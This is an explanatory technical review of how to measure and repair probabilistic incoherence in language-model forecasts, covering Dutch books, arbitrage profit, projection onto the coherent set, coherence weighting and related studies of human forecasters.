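# Techniques for making language-model forecasts probabilistically coherent

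## What coherence asks of a set of forecasts, and how far language models miss it

A probabilistic forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event whose outcome is not yet known. Large language models now make such forecasts about elections, prices and wars, often after searching the web for evidence. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question,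 a margin well within chance (p = 0.935), though four of the professionals outscored every individual bot.

A language model may answer single questions well and still give forecasts that contradict each other. Suppose a model puts the chance that a candidate wins an election by at least 1% of the vote at 0.40 and, in a separate session, puts the chance of a win by at least 5% at 0.50. Every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so the second probability cannot exceed the first, and at least one of the two must be wrong. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give this toy example in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* and consider such conflicts typical of forecasting systems built on language models.

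Each question usually goes to the model in a separate run, without access to the other runs' answers, and this does nothing to prevent incoherence. If the system searches the web, each run also gathers its own evidence. Yuan and colleagues imagine the 1% run focusing on nomination procedures and coalition management inside the party while the 5% run reads about the economy and the polls, and either line of reasoning may be sensible.

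Training may add a second cause, which *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) describes mathematically. In training text, the style of a passage is evidence about its author, and so about what the passage will claim. Suppose authors who write in one style affirm a claim with probability (1 + ρ)/2, and authors who write in another affirm it with probability (1 − ρ)/2. A model that predicted the text perfectly would reproduce both probabilities. With ρ at 0.2, it would give the same claim 0.60 in one wording and 0.40 in the other. But a user picks a wording freely, and that choice carries no information about whether the claim is true. More text of the same kind would not close the gap, because even a perfect predictor would have it. The size of the effect in deployed models, which go through much further training, has to be measured separately.

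### Events, atoms and the coherent set

Here, an event is anything that will either happen or not happen by a stated date. A list of related events divides the possible futures into atoms, the finest outcomes that the list can distinguish. The election pair has three atoms: the candidate wins by 5% or more, wins by at least 1% but less than 5%, or does neither. Assigning the atoms probabilities that sum to 1 fixes the probability of every event on the list, because an event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its atoms.

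Forecasts are coherent if some way of spreading probability over the atoms would produce them. The coherent set contains every coherent probability vector for a given list of events. For the election pair, with the 1% forecast written first, this set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the point (0.40, 0.50) lies slightly outside its longest side. Longer lists give the same kind of shape in more dimensions. Each corner corresponds to one atom, with a 1 for each event that occurs under that atom and a 0 for each that doesn't, and the coherent set fills the space between the corners. If the events have no logical connection, the coherent set is the whole cube and every vector is coherent.

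Most experiments test one relation at a time. In the table, p(A) is the forecast for event A, and p(B | A) is the forecast for B given that A happens.

| Relation | When it applies | What coherence requires |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "not A" happens exactly when A does not | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 |
| Partition | exactly one of A₁, …, Aₖ must happen | p(A₁) + … + p(Aₖ) = 1 |
| Nesting | A implies B | p(A) ≤ p(B) |
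| Paraphrase | A and B are the same event in different words | p(A) = p(B) |
| Conjunction | any two events | max(p(A) + p(B) − 1, 0) ≤ p(A and B) ≤ min(p(A), p(B)) |
| Conditional probability | any two events | p(A) × p(B \| A) = p(A and B) |
| Expected evidence | any two events | p(A) = p(A \| B) × p(B) + p(A \| not B) × (1 − p(B)) |

Yuan and colleagues work with the first three rows. Every row except partition is among the ten relations that Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. The last row, the least familiar, requires today's forecast for A to equal the average of the forecasts one would make after learning that B happened and after learning that it didn't, each weighted by the probability of that outcome.

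A violation is the amount by which a group of forecasts breaks one of these relations; for the election pair it is 0.10. Checking relations one at a time can miss inconsistencies. For example, if three rival candidates each have a forecast probability of 0.40, any two sum to 0.80, which is allowed, but all three sum to 1.20, which exceeds the maximum of 1.

### De Finetti's theorem and the size of a miss

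In 1937, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published a test that covers every relation at once. Each forecast serves as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and a bettor can buy or sell tickets at those prices. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that guarantees the bettor a profit whatever happens. As Andrews and Sarkar (2026) state the theorem in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, forecasts for a finite list of events are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them.

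The election pair illustrates the theorem. A bettor who buys the 1% ticket for $0.40 and sells the 5% ticket for $0.50 gains at least $0.10 whatever the result. If the candidate wins by 5% or more, both tickets pay and the payouts cancel out. If the margin falls between 1% and 5%, only the 1% ticket pays, and the bettor collects an extra dollar. Otherwise, neither ticket pays.

If the prices come from a single probability distribution, every bet has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so no set of bets can win in every atom. This proves one half of the theorem. For the other half, the coherent forecasts form a solid with flat faces, and an incoherent set of forecasts is a point outside it. A plane separates the point from the solid, and its coefficients give the amount to stake on each event for a sure profit.

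A yes-or-no verdict is of limited use for language models, because nearly any list of separately elicited numbers will be off by something. Andrews and Sarkar therefore measure how much a bettor could win. Let bᵢ be the stake on event i, with a negative stake meaning a bet against it; let pᵢ be the model's forecast; and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens under atom j and 0 if it does not. Their arbitrage profit is

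max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], subject to |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

The inner part is the bettor's result in the worst atom, and the bettor chooses stakes to make that result as good as possible. Total stakes are capped because otherwise anyone who found a Dutch book could keep doubling the bets. This is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly.

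The arbitrage profit also measures how far the forecasts are from coherence, which is more useful for repairing them. It equals the smallest x such that some coherent vector lies within x of the forecasts on every event. Under the distribution behind the nearest coherent vector, each unit staked has expected winnings of at most the gap between the stated forecast and the coherent one. The bettor's total expected winnings therefore cannot exceed the largest gap, and neither can the guaranteed profit, since a guaranteed profit cannot exceed an expected one. The minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, shows that the profit equals this bound. Links of this kind between Dutch books and distance are older than language models. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* credits Schervish and colleagues (2002), Potyka (2014), and De Bona and Finger (2015).

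One of Andrews and Sarkar's cases illustrates both readings. They asked a model about a stock's next daily return, z, in units of its recent standard deviation. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 that z would fall between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. A bettor with one unit to stake buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. Whatever z turns out to be, the payouts cancel, and the bettor keeps a third of the 0.0334 difference, about 0.011. Moving each forecast by that same 0.011, the narrow ones up and the wide one down, gives 0.411, 0.394 and 0.806, and the first two now add up to the third, apart from rounding.

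So the profit looks smaller than the violation, by a factor that depends on how many events share the error. A negation or nesting pair on its own yields a profit of half its violation, which is 0.05 for the election pair.

### How far current models miss

Andrews and Sarkar applied the measure to fifteen models. They drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, giving 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they gave each model the previous sixty daily returns, scaled as above, without the company's name. The next day's return could fall in one of four ranges, with edges at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges can combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. The researchers asked about each event in a fresh session to mimic ordinary use, where questions come from different people who share no context.

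The stock returns later became known, so the forecasts could also be scored for accuracy. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.40 scores 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it does not, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Some of the work on coherence instead uses the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so higher is better. With natural logarithms, the same 0.40 forecast scores −0.92 if the event happens and −0.51 if it does not. The practical difference is at the extremes, because the logarithmic penalty is unlimited for a forecaster who gives probability 0 to something that then occurs. Under either score, a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability they actually hold.

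The most coherent model in the survey was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. Its mean arbitrage profit was 0.0021 per unit staked, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0015 to 0.0027. This is small but too large to be rounding error, because the models had to answer to four decimal places, and rounding at that precision can produce a profit of at most 0.00005. The profit reached 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and 0.01 on six, so the worked example above shows one of the model's less coherent days.

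At the other end, Mistral Small 3.2 had a mean profit of 0.199, so on an average stock-day any coherent set of probabilities differed from its forecasts by roughly 20 percentage points on at least one event. Mean profit varies by a factor of nearly 100 across the fifteen models, while their Brier scores range only from 0.197 to 0.216. Ranking the models by coherence still gives nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical orderings.

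Andrews and Sarkar emphasise that coherence varies more than accuracy, and on these data it does. Part of the contrast comes from the task, though, because next-day stock returns are close to unpredictable, which leaves little room for one model to be more accurate than another. If scaled returns were exactly normally distributed, a forecaster who knew only that would expect a Brier score of about 0.205 on these 14 events, near the middle of the fifteen models' range. The models might differ more in accuracy in a more predictable domain.

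Fourteen events about one stock on one day are also a fairly easy case. In a further experiment, Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B the histories of two stocks and asked about each stock separately, then about the sixteen joint outcomes (stock A in one range and stock B in another). Adding the joint questions raised the mean profit by 0.0024. Questions that spanned several days also raised it.

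Some of that rise is built into the measure. A bettor can always ignore a new ticket, so adding events can never lower the arbitrage profit. Andrews and Sarkar controlled for this by keeping the number of events at eight, four about single stocks and four joint, and changing only the joint events. In the linked version, the four joint events together made up one of the single-stock events, which adds an equation the forecasts must satisfy. In the dispersed version, each joint event belonged to a different single-stock event. The profit was 0.00097 higher in the linked version. In the equivalent test across two days, linking raised it by 0.0021, about as much as the model's average profit in the basic survey. The logical connections themselves therefore add to the incoherence, even in the model that did best on simple questions.

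Stock returns are a narrow domain, and the follow-up experiments used a single model, but evidence from ordinary forecasting questions is similar, with larger misses. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 web search and asked it ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, along with logically related variants written by another model. Before any correction, the mean squared violation of negation was 0.047, a root-mean-square miss of about 0.22, as when the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1.22. For partitions with three or more members, the mean squared violation was 0.224, or a miss of about 0.47. Squaring gives extra weight to the worst cases, so these are not typical errors, but some of the sums must have been far off. Nesting violations were smaller, averaging 0.019 between neighbouring steps of a chain.

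In 2024 Paleka and colleagues counted failures instead, using a different arbitrage measure based on a market maker. They counted a set of forecasts as a failure if it was at least as inconsistent as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. On questions taken from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed on 58% of negation pairs, 56% of paraphrases, 41% of conditional-probability groups and 27% of nested pairs. The paraphrase figure is striking because that relation requires no probability theory, only the same answer to the same question. The three studies measure incoherence in different units, so their numbers do not show a trend from 2024 to 2026.

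### Coherence is not accuracy

A forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still useless. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No Dutch book exists against that person, but almost all of their forecasts will be wrong. Paleka and colleagues point out a simpler strategy, answering 50% to every question. This satisfies the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks without any knowledge of the world, though it would fail on a three-way partition because the probabilities would sum to more than 1.

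Incoherent forecasts can still be accurate. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.05 and its negation 0.90 is incoherent, because the two sum to 0.95 instead of 1. But if the event doesn't happen, the pair has a Brier score of about 0.006, which is better than the 0.25 for a coherent forecast of 0.5 and 0.5.

The rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy was measured across different models, and a stronger model is likely to be better at both without one causing the other. The correlation therefore does not show that making a model more coherent will make it more accurate. Leaked knowledge could also contribute to the correlation. Several of the fifteen models learned from data later than the dates in the survey, and a model that had memorised the outcomes would score perfectly on both accuracy and coherence. Andrews and Sarkar flag this risk for the accuracy scores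 of every model except GPT-OSS-120B.

Paleka and colleagues' results give further reason for caution. Across the forecasters they tested, violations of the conditional-probability relation correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that broke the rule more tended to be slightly more accurate. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the overall correlation to better models being both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, also correlated with Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets, but there is little reason to expect that training a model on exam questions would fix its election forecasts.

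Testing whether coherence improves forecasts requires taking a base forecaster (the model or system whose forecasts need repair), changing its answers so that they cohere, and scoring them before and after. Researchers have tried four families of technique. Projection replaces the forecasts with the nearest vector in the coherent set. Arbitrage methods generate related questions and adjust the base forecaster's answers until no combination of bets at those odds guarantees a profit. A third family changes how the forecasts are obtained, either by averaging repeated runs or by asking related questions in a single prompt. Fine-tuning trains a model further, partly rewarding it for coherence.

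## The theorem behind projection onto the coherent set

Projection needs only the forecasts and the logical relations between the events, but its result depends on how one measures distance to the coherent set. The arbitrage profit corresponds to the largest change to any single forecast, and several coherent vectors can tie for closest by that measure. Euclidean projection minimises the sum of the squared changes, and exactly one coherent vector achieves that minimum.

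Let fᵢ be the base forecaster's probability for event i, gᵢ the repaired probability and πⱼ the probability of atom j. As before, Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens under atom j and 0 otherwise. The task is to

minimise Σᵢ (gᵢ − fᵢ)², where gᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ πⱼ, every πⱼ is at least 0, and Σⱼ πⱼ = 1.

This is a quadratic programme, which standard software can solve. For the election pair, (0.40, 0.50), the solution is (0.45, 0.45), which replaces both forecasts with their average.

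Projecting an incoherent set of forecasts onto the coherent set lowers their total squared error in every possible outcome, so the improvement in accuracy is certain before any of the questions resolves. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, trace this argument to de Finetti, who worked with squared error, and extend it to other scores.

### Why the total error always falls

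The proof uses two properties of the coherent set. The set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two coherent vectors is also coherent, because mixing their underlying probability distributions in the same proportions produces that vector. It also contains every outcome vector (a list of 0s and 1s showing which events happened), because these vectors are its corners.

Let f be the original vector, g its projection and v the outcome vector. Take a small step from g towards v, to the point g + ε(v − g). By convexity this point is coherent. Since g is the nearest coherent vector to f, the new point cannot be nearer:

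|g + ε(v − g) − f|² ≥ |g − f|².

Expanding the left side and cancelling leaves

2ε (g − f)·(v − g) + ε² |v − g|² ≥ 0,

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up. Divide by ε and let it shrink to zero. The second term disappears, so (g − f)·(v − g) is at least 0. Geometrically, the lines from g to f and from g to v meet at a right angle or wider. Now go from f to v by way of g:

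|v − f|² = |g − f|² + |v − g|² + 2 (g − f)·(v − g) ≥ |g − f|² + |v − g|².

The left side is the total squared error before the repair, and |v − g|² is the total afterwards. The total therefore falls by at least |g − f|², the squared distance that the forecasts moved. The same argument works for any other coherent vector v, such as the true probabilities.

Projection moves each forecast in the election pair by 0.05, so it reduces the total squared error by at least 0.005. The table gives the squared errors before and after projection.

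| Result | "At least 1%" question | "At least 5%" question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither event happens | 0.16 → 0.2025 | 0.25 → 0.2025 | 0.41 → 0.405 |
| Win by at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.36 → 0.3025 | 0.25 → 0.2025 | 0.61 → 0.505 |
| Win by 5% or more | 0.36 → 0.3025 | 0.25 → 0.3025 | 0.61 → 0.605 |

The top and bottom rows show exactly the guaranteed gain. In the middle row the gain is much larger, 0.105, because only one of the two events occurs, and it is the one the original forecasts rated less likely.

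The guaranteed gain shrinks with the square of the violation. A nesting or negation pair with a violation of d gains at least d²/2 in total, which is 0.005 for a violation of 0.10 and only 0.0002 for a violation of 0.02. Predd and colleagues also prove the converse: if a forecast vector is already coherent, no other vector scores at least as well in every outcome, so only incoherent forecasters can be sure of improving.

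### What happens to the target question

The error rises from 0.16 to 0.2025 on the 1% question in the top row of the table, and from 0.25 to 0.3025 on the 5% question in the bottom row. The theorem applies to the total error over all the projected questions, but a user usually wants an answer to one particular question.

No repair can give the same guarantee for a single open question, because raising the forecast makes it worse if the event doesn't happen, and lowering it makes it worse if the event does. This matters most for systems that generate related questions to correct a target question. In the ForecastBench experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the average group contained 7.23 questions, only one of which came from the benchmark, so all of the guaranteed gain could go to the other questions.

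Yuan and colleagues make a related objection. If the true probabilities for the election pair are (0.40, 0.30), the forecast for the 1% question was exactly right, and projection "needlessly corrupted" it by moving it to 0.45. They conclude that whether projection helps depends entirely on the true probabilities, which nobody observes.

That holds for each question alone but not for the pair. A question's expected Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability, plus a term that doesn't depend on the forecast, so we only need to compare squared distances. With true probabilities of (0.40, 0.30), the squared distance rises from 0 to 0.0025 on the 1% question but falls from 0.04 to 0.0225 on the 5% question, so the total falls from 0.04 to 0.025. With true probabilities of (0.50, 0.40), both forecasts improve and the total falls from 0.02 to 0.005. For any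 true probabilities, the pair's expected total Brier score falls by 0.005 plus a tenth of the probability that the winning margin lands between 1% and 5%.

*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives an example where projection does more harm to the target question. A forecaster always gives event A a probability of 0 or 1 and is always right, but always gives "not A" a probability of 0.5. Projection turns (1, 0.5) into (0.75, 0.25) and (0, 0.5) into (0.25, 0.75). The total squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.125 each time, as the theorem requires. But the forecasts for A, which were perfect, are now off by 0.25, so anyone who cares only about A is worse off.

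Kato points out that both sets of answers in the example are perfectly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, even though every pair is incoherent. The paper also proves a limit much like the one above. Incoherence can sometimes establish, without any outcomes, that a group's weighted average calibration error exceeds some amount, but it cannot attribute that error to a given question without assumptions about the others.

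Real forecasts show a milder version of the problem. In Yuan and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations. Projecting a negation pair amounts to averaging two forecasts of the same event, the direct one and 1 minus the forecast for the negation. The averaged forecast's Brier score is the mean of the two scores less a quarter of the mean squared violation. With the mean squared violation of 0.047 given earlier, that comes to about 0.152. This is clearly better than the pair's average of 0.164, but no better than leaving the original questions alone. (Projection with all three kinds of relation did lower the score on the original questions, though only slightly.)

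### Giving better forecasts more weight

Euclidean projection treats every forecast as equally reliable. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues interpret it statistically in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*. If each stated forecast is a coherent probability plus random noise, and the noise is equally large for every forecast, projection finds the coherent probabilities that make the stated ones most likely. When some forecasts are noisier than others, the noisier ones should be adjusted more.

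A negation pair shows by how much. Let the model give a for event A and b for "not A", and let p be the true probability of A. Then a and 1 − b are two estimates of p. Suppose that their errors are independent and average zero, with variances σ₁² and σ₂². A weighted average of the two, wa + (1 − w)(1 − b), has error variance

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂².

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²). If d = a + b − 1 is the signed violation, the best coherent forecast for A is therefore

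a − d × σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²).

The adjustment divides the violation among the forecasts in proportion to their error variances. Minimising the sum of squared changes, with each squared change divided by that forecast's error variance, gives the same answer, so the adjustment is still a projection, but with a different measure of distance.

Suppose a is 0.60 with a standard error of 0.05, and b is 0.50 with a standard error of 0.10. The variances are 0.0025 and 0.01, so the weighted rule removes a fifth of the 0.10 violation by lowering the forecast for A to 0.58, and the rest by lowering the forecast for "not A" to 0.42. The error variance of the forecast for A drops to 0.0020. Equal weights would put A at 0.55 with a variance of 0.0031, above the uncorrected forecast's 0.0025. In general, unweighted projection of a negation pair makes the better forecast worse on average when the other's error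 variance is more than three times as large. In Kato's example, the forecast for A has no error, so the weighted rule leaves it unchanged.

Weighting also changes the theorem's guarantee, because the proof then shows only that the weighted total squared error cannot rise. In the numerical example, if A does not happen, the ordinary total rises from 0.61 to 0.673, while the weighted total, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, falls from 0.3380 to 0.3364.

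Estimating the variances is harder. Past questions with known outcomes give the best evidence. Rerunning the model is easier but measures only the scatter between runs. A model's errors on two questions are also likely to be correlated, which violates the assumption of independence. If the true probability of A is 0.50 and a shared bias leads the model to answer 0.70 for A and 0.30 for "not A", the forecasts are already coherent, so projection leaves them unchanged whatever the weights.

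### Other scores and their matching distances

Similar guarantees hold for other proper scores, meaning scores that reward honest reporting. Each proper score has a matching distance, which is the extra penalty to expect from stating q when the probability is really p. For squared error this distance is (p − q)². For the logarithmic score, treated as a penalty by reversing its sign, it is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

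known as the binary Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Both are Bregman divergences, which measure how far a convex function rises above its tangent. Predd and colleagues show that the small-step argument above works for this whole family. For any continuous proper score, every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative that scores strictly better in every outcome. Hess and Levine (2024) state in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* that projecting with the matching distance reduces the total penalty by at least the distance from the original forecasts to the coherent set, just as with squared error.

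The choice of projection makes little difference for the election pair. Projection for the logarithmic score takes the geometric mean of the two forecasts' odds, which gives a probability of 0.4495 for both events, compared with 0.45 under Euclidean projection.

The choice of score matters a great deal for forecasts near 0 or 1. Hess and Levine consider three events of which exactly one must happen, with forecasts of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.99. Projection for the logarithmic score produces 0.01, 0.11 and 0.89, so the near-certain forecast stays high. Euclidean projection, which is certain to improve the Brier score, produces 0, 0.305 and 0.695. If the first event then happens, the logarithmic penalty is infinite, whereas the penalty for the original 0.10 would have been only 2.3 on that question.

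*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) contains several impossibility results for projections meant to improve forecasts under a whole family of Bregman divergences at once, and finds that such universal improvement is possible only under restrictive conditions. A forecaster who wants guaranteed improvement therefore generally has to know the scoring rule before projecting.

Hess and Levine also give a case in which p and q should be swapped in the logarithmic distance. Suppose each forecast comes from a different expert, who has watched some number of independent trials of one event and reports the fraction in which it happened. The most likely coherent probabilities then minimise the swapped distance, with each expert weighted by the number of trials. If all the experts report on the same event, the result is the ordinary weighted average of their forecasts. This method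 models the pooling of separate evidence, and it does not have the outcome-by-outcome guarantee for the logarithmic score.

### Wrong relations and conditional forecasts

The proof assumes that the real outcome is a corner of the coherent set. This assumption can fail when two questions look logically connected but resolve by different rules. If the 1% question resolves on the certified count and the 5% question on a broadcaster's election-night figure, the first can resolve "no" and the second "yes". In that outcome, projecting the election pair raises the total squared error from 0.41 to 0.505.

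*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* analyses the case in which the true distribution is only close to the coherent set. For squared error, a short extension of the proof shows that if the true probabilities lie a distance δ from the set and projection moves the forecasts a distance m, the expected total gain is at least m² − 2δm. Projection therefore still helps on average when it moves the forecasts by more than 2δ. Smaller corrections are riskier because an error in the relations can easily outweigh them.

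Leaving out a doubtful relation is safer than including it. Omitting the relation makes the coherent set larger, so the set still contains every real outcome and the guarantee still holds, although the guaranteed gain may shrink. Yuan and colleagues used a language model to filter out generated questions that lacked the intended relation. They then checked 50 approved groups by hand for each of the three relations and found no mistakes, which puts the error rate for each relation below 5.82% with 95% confidence.

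Conditional forecasts make the coherent set non-convex, because the rule p(A) × p(B | A) = p(A and B) multiplies two of the forecasts together. For example, if we write the forecasts as (p(A), p(B | A), p(A and B)), then (0.8, 0.2, 0.16) and (0.2, 0.8, 0.16) are both coherent. Their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 0.16), is incoherent because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.16.

The scoring also changes, since "B given A" has no outcome if A never happens. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) describes de Finetti's solution, which is to cancel the penalty when the condition fails. The coherent vector nearest to the incoherent midpoint above is about (0.471, 0.471, 0.222). Under de Finetti's rule, moving the forecasts from the midpoint to this vector raises the total penalty from 0.526 to 0.551 if A happens and B does not, so the guarantee fails even though every relation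 is correct.

The same paper reports that, for conditional events, a penalty test identifies the same coherent forecasts under every bounded, continuous and strictly proper score. But moving to the nearest coherent forecast no longer reliably repairs an incoherent one. A simple workaround is to ask about "A and B" instead of "B given A", project that forecast together with the forecast for A, and then divide the projected probability of "A and B" by that of A. The theorem covers the projected forecasts for A and for "A and B", but not their ratio.

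### Too many atoms

The optimisation problem at the start of this section has one variable for each atom. Ten events with no logical connection have 1,024 atoms, and thirty have more than a billion. The running time of Hess and Levine's method grows slightly faster than the number of events times the number of atoms, so it is practical for a handful of questions but not for hundreds. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Even checking for coherence can involve deciding whether a set of complicated logical statements could all be true together.

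The algorithm divides the forecasts into small overlapping groups. It projects one group onto its coherent set, then the next, and keeps cycling through the groups. Each step projects onto a set that contains every fully coherent vector, so by the same argument as before, no step can move the forecasts further from any of those vectors, including the eventual outcome. The total squared error therefore never rises, even if the user stops after a few rounds.

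The shortcut does not guarantee full coherence. The three rival candidates from the previous section, each with a probability of 0.40, pass every check on pairs and fail only when all three are in the same group. When some relations are inequalities, the method may also converge to a vector that satisfies every group but is not the nearest such vector.

*Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016), which deals with prediction markets that have many linked contracts, replaces the projection with a series of simpler problems. Each problem is to find the single best atom in a given direction. An integer programme, which searches for solutions in whole numbers, can do this from a compact description of the rules instead of an exponentially long list of atoms, but each step can still be slow.

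Yuan and colleagues' question groups are small enough not to need these methods. Satisfying each relation separately is also enough to make a group coherent, as long as the generated questions have no unlisted connections. This is because the negation, the partition and the nested chain share only the target question, so one can always combine coherent forecasts for the three parts into a single distribution by treating the parts as independent given the target's outcome.

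## Studies of coherence repair in human forecasts and markets

Researchers first used projection on panels of human experts. In *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, Osherson and Vardi (2006) considered experts who each give probabilities for their own list of events, some simple and some logically complex. The lists involve overlapping facts, so the combined forecasts will probably be incoherent. To fix this, they proposed the coherent approximation principle, which projects the whole panel's forecasts together. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) calls the idea behind it "minimal mutilation".

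A panel's forecasts can be incoherent even when each member's are coherent. Suppose two experts answer only the 1% question from the election pair, each with 0.40, and a third answers only the 5% question, with 0.50. The coherent forecasts that minimise the sum of the three squared changes are 0.433 for both events, the average of all three forecasts. The same method would give 0.45 for a single forecaster who answered 0.40 and 0.50, but the panel's result is lower because two experts gave the lower number.

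If every expert answers every question, projecting all their forecasts at once gives the same result as averaging the forecasts and then projecting the average. Unlike plain averaging, projection also works when experts skip questions. Predd, Osherson, Kulkarni and colleagues (2008) extended projection to this case in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*. They tested the method on sports and economic forecasts and reported gains competitive with those of other methods.

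### Repairing forecasts and weighting people

Coherence can also help decide which forecasters to rely on. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, give an example with four hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. An analyst gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which sum to 1.2. Projection subtracts 0.05 from each, leaving 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. The distance moved, d, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so d is 0.10 here.

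Coherence weighting uses that distance, d, to set each analyst's weight in the group's average. With the study's settings, the weight is e^(−5d). A perfectly coherent analyst gets a weight of 1, and the one in the example gets 0.61. Someone who answers 0.5 to all four hypotheses, as people often do when they have no idea, has a distance of 0.5 and gets a weight of 0.08. The group forecast is the weighted average of the repaired forecasts, and it is already coherent because the set of coherent forecasts is convex.

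Coherence weighting helps only if people who contradict themselves less also know more. General-knowledge questions seem to meet that condition. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, used questions such as who first walked on the moon. Repairing the answers made them more accurate, and weighting the repaired answers by coherence improved accuracy substantially further. The method can work with few extra questions. Olson and Karvetski (2013), in *Improving expert judgment by coherence weighting*, were interested in only one probability in each set and used just two additional judgments to measure coherence.

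*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) uses the largest collection of human forecasts in this literature. Before the 2008 US presidential election, about 16,000 people gave more than 300,000 probabilities for state results and for combinations of up to three of them. As in the general-knowledge study, coherence weighting outperformed equal weighting.

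### Separating repair, averaging and weighting

Mandel and colleagues' own experiment makes the three effects easier to separate. Fifty British intelligence analysts read about a person from a fictitious region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of its population. Two tribes were friendly and two were hostile. The analysts also learned how common each of twelve attributes was in each tribe, and which of these attributes the person had. They then gave the probability that the person belonged to each tribe, followed by the probabilities that the person came from a friendly tribe or a hostile one.

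Half the analysts used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a structured technique that intelligence agencies teach to guard against bias. Their four tribe probabilities summed to 1.77 on average, against 1.54 for the other half. Both groups came much closer to 1 on the two-way question, where the friendly and hostile probabilities summed to 0.95 and 0.98. The analysts gave the four tribe probabilities one after another on the same page, which usually reduces incoherence, so their sums might be even further from 1 if the questions came at different times.

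The researchers compared the answers with probabilities calculated by Bayes' rule, assuming that the attributes were independent within each tribe. These probabilities were 0.08, 0.15, 0.46 and 0.31. Accuracy is measured by mean absolute error, the average gap between an answer and the calculated probability. The last two rows of the table are benchmarks calculated from the same figures.

| Forecasts | Mean absolute error |
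|---|---|
| Individual analysts, as stated | 0.23 |
| Individual analysts, repaired by projection | 0.15 |
| Individual analysts, each answer divided by the sum of the four | 0.13 |
| All 50 analysts, repaired by projection and averaged equally | 0.09 |
| Random numbers between 0 and 1 | 0.33 |
| Random numbers, repaired by projection | 0.21 |
| 0.25 for every tribe | 0.135 |
| Each tribe's share of the population | 0.095 |

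Repair removed 35% of the analysts' error. But it also removed about 36% of the error in random numbers, so an improvement of this size doesn't require the original answers to contain any knowledge. Four independent random numbers sum to 2 on average, and lowering probabilities whose total is far too high makes them more accurate. After repair, the typical analyst was still slightly less accurate than someone who answered 0.25 every time.

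Across both groups, the analysts' probabilities for the four tribes summed to about 1.66 on average, and averaging all 50 raw forecasts leaves that sum unchanged. Because the sum is 0.66 too high across four tribes, the averaged raw forecasts must have a mean absolute error of at least 0.16. Averaging combined with coherence repair reduced the error to 0.09. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first few analysts, and beyond groups of three, adding one more analyst made no significant difference.

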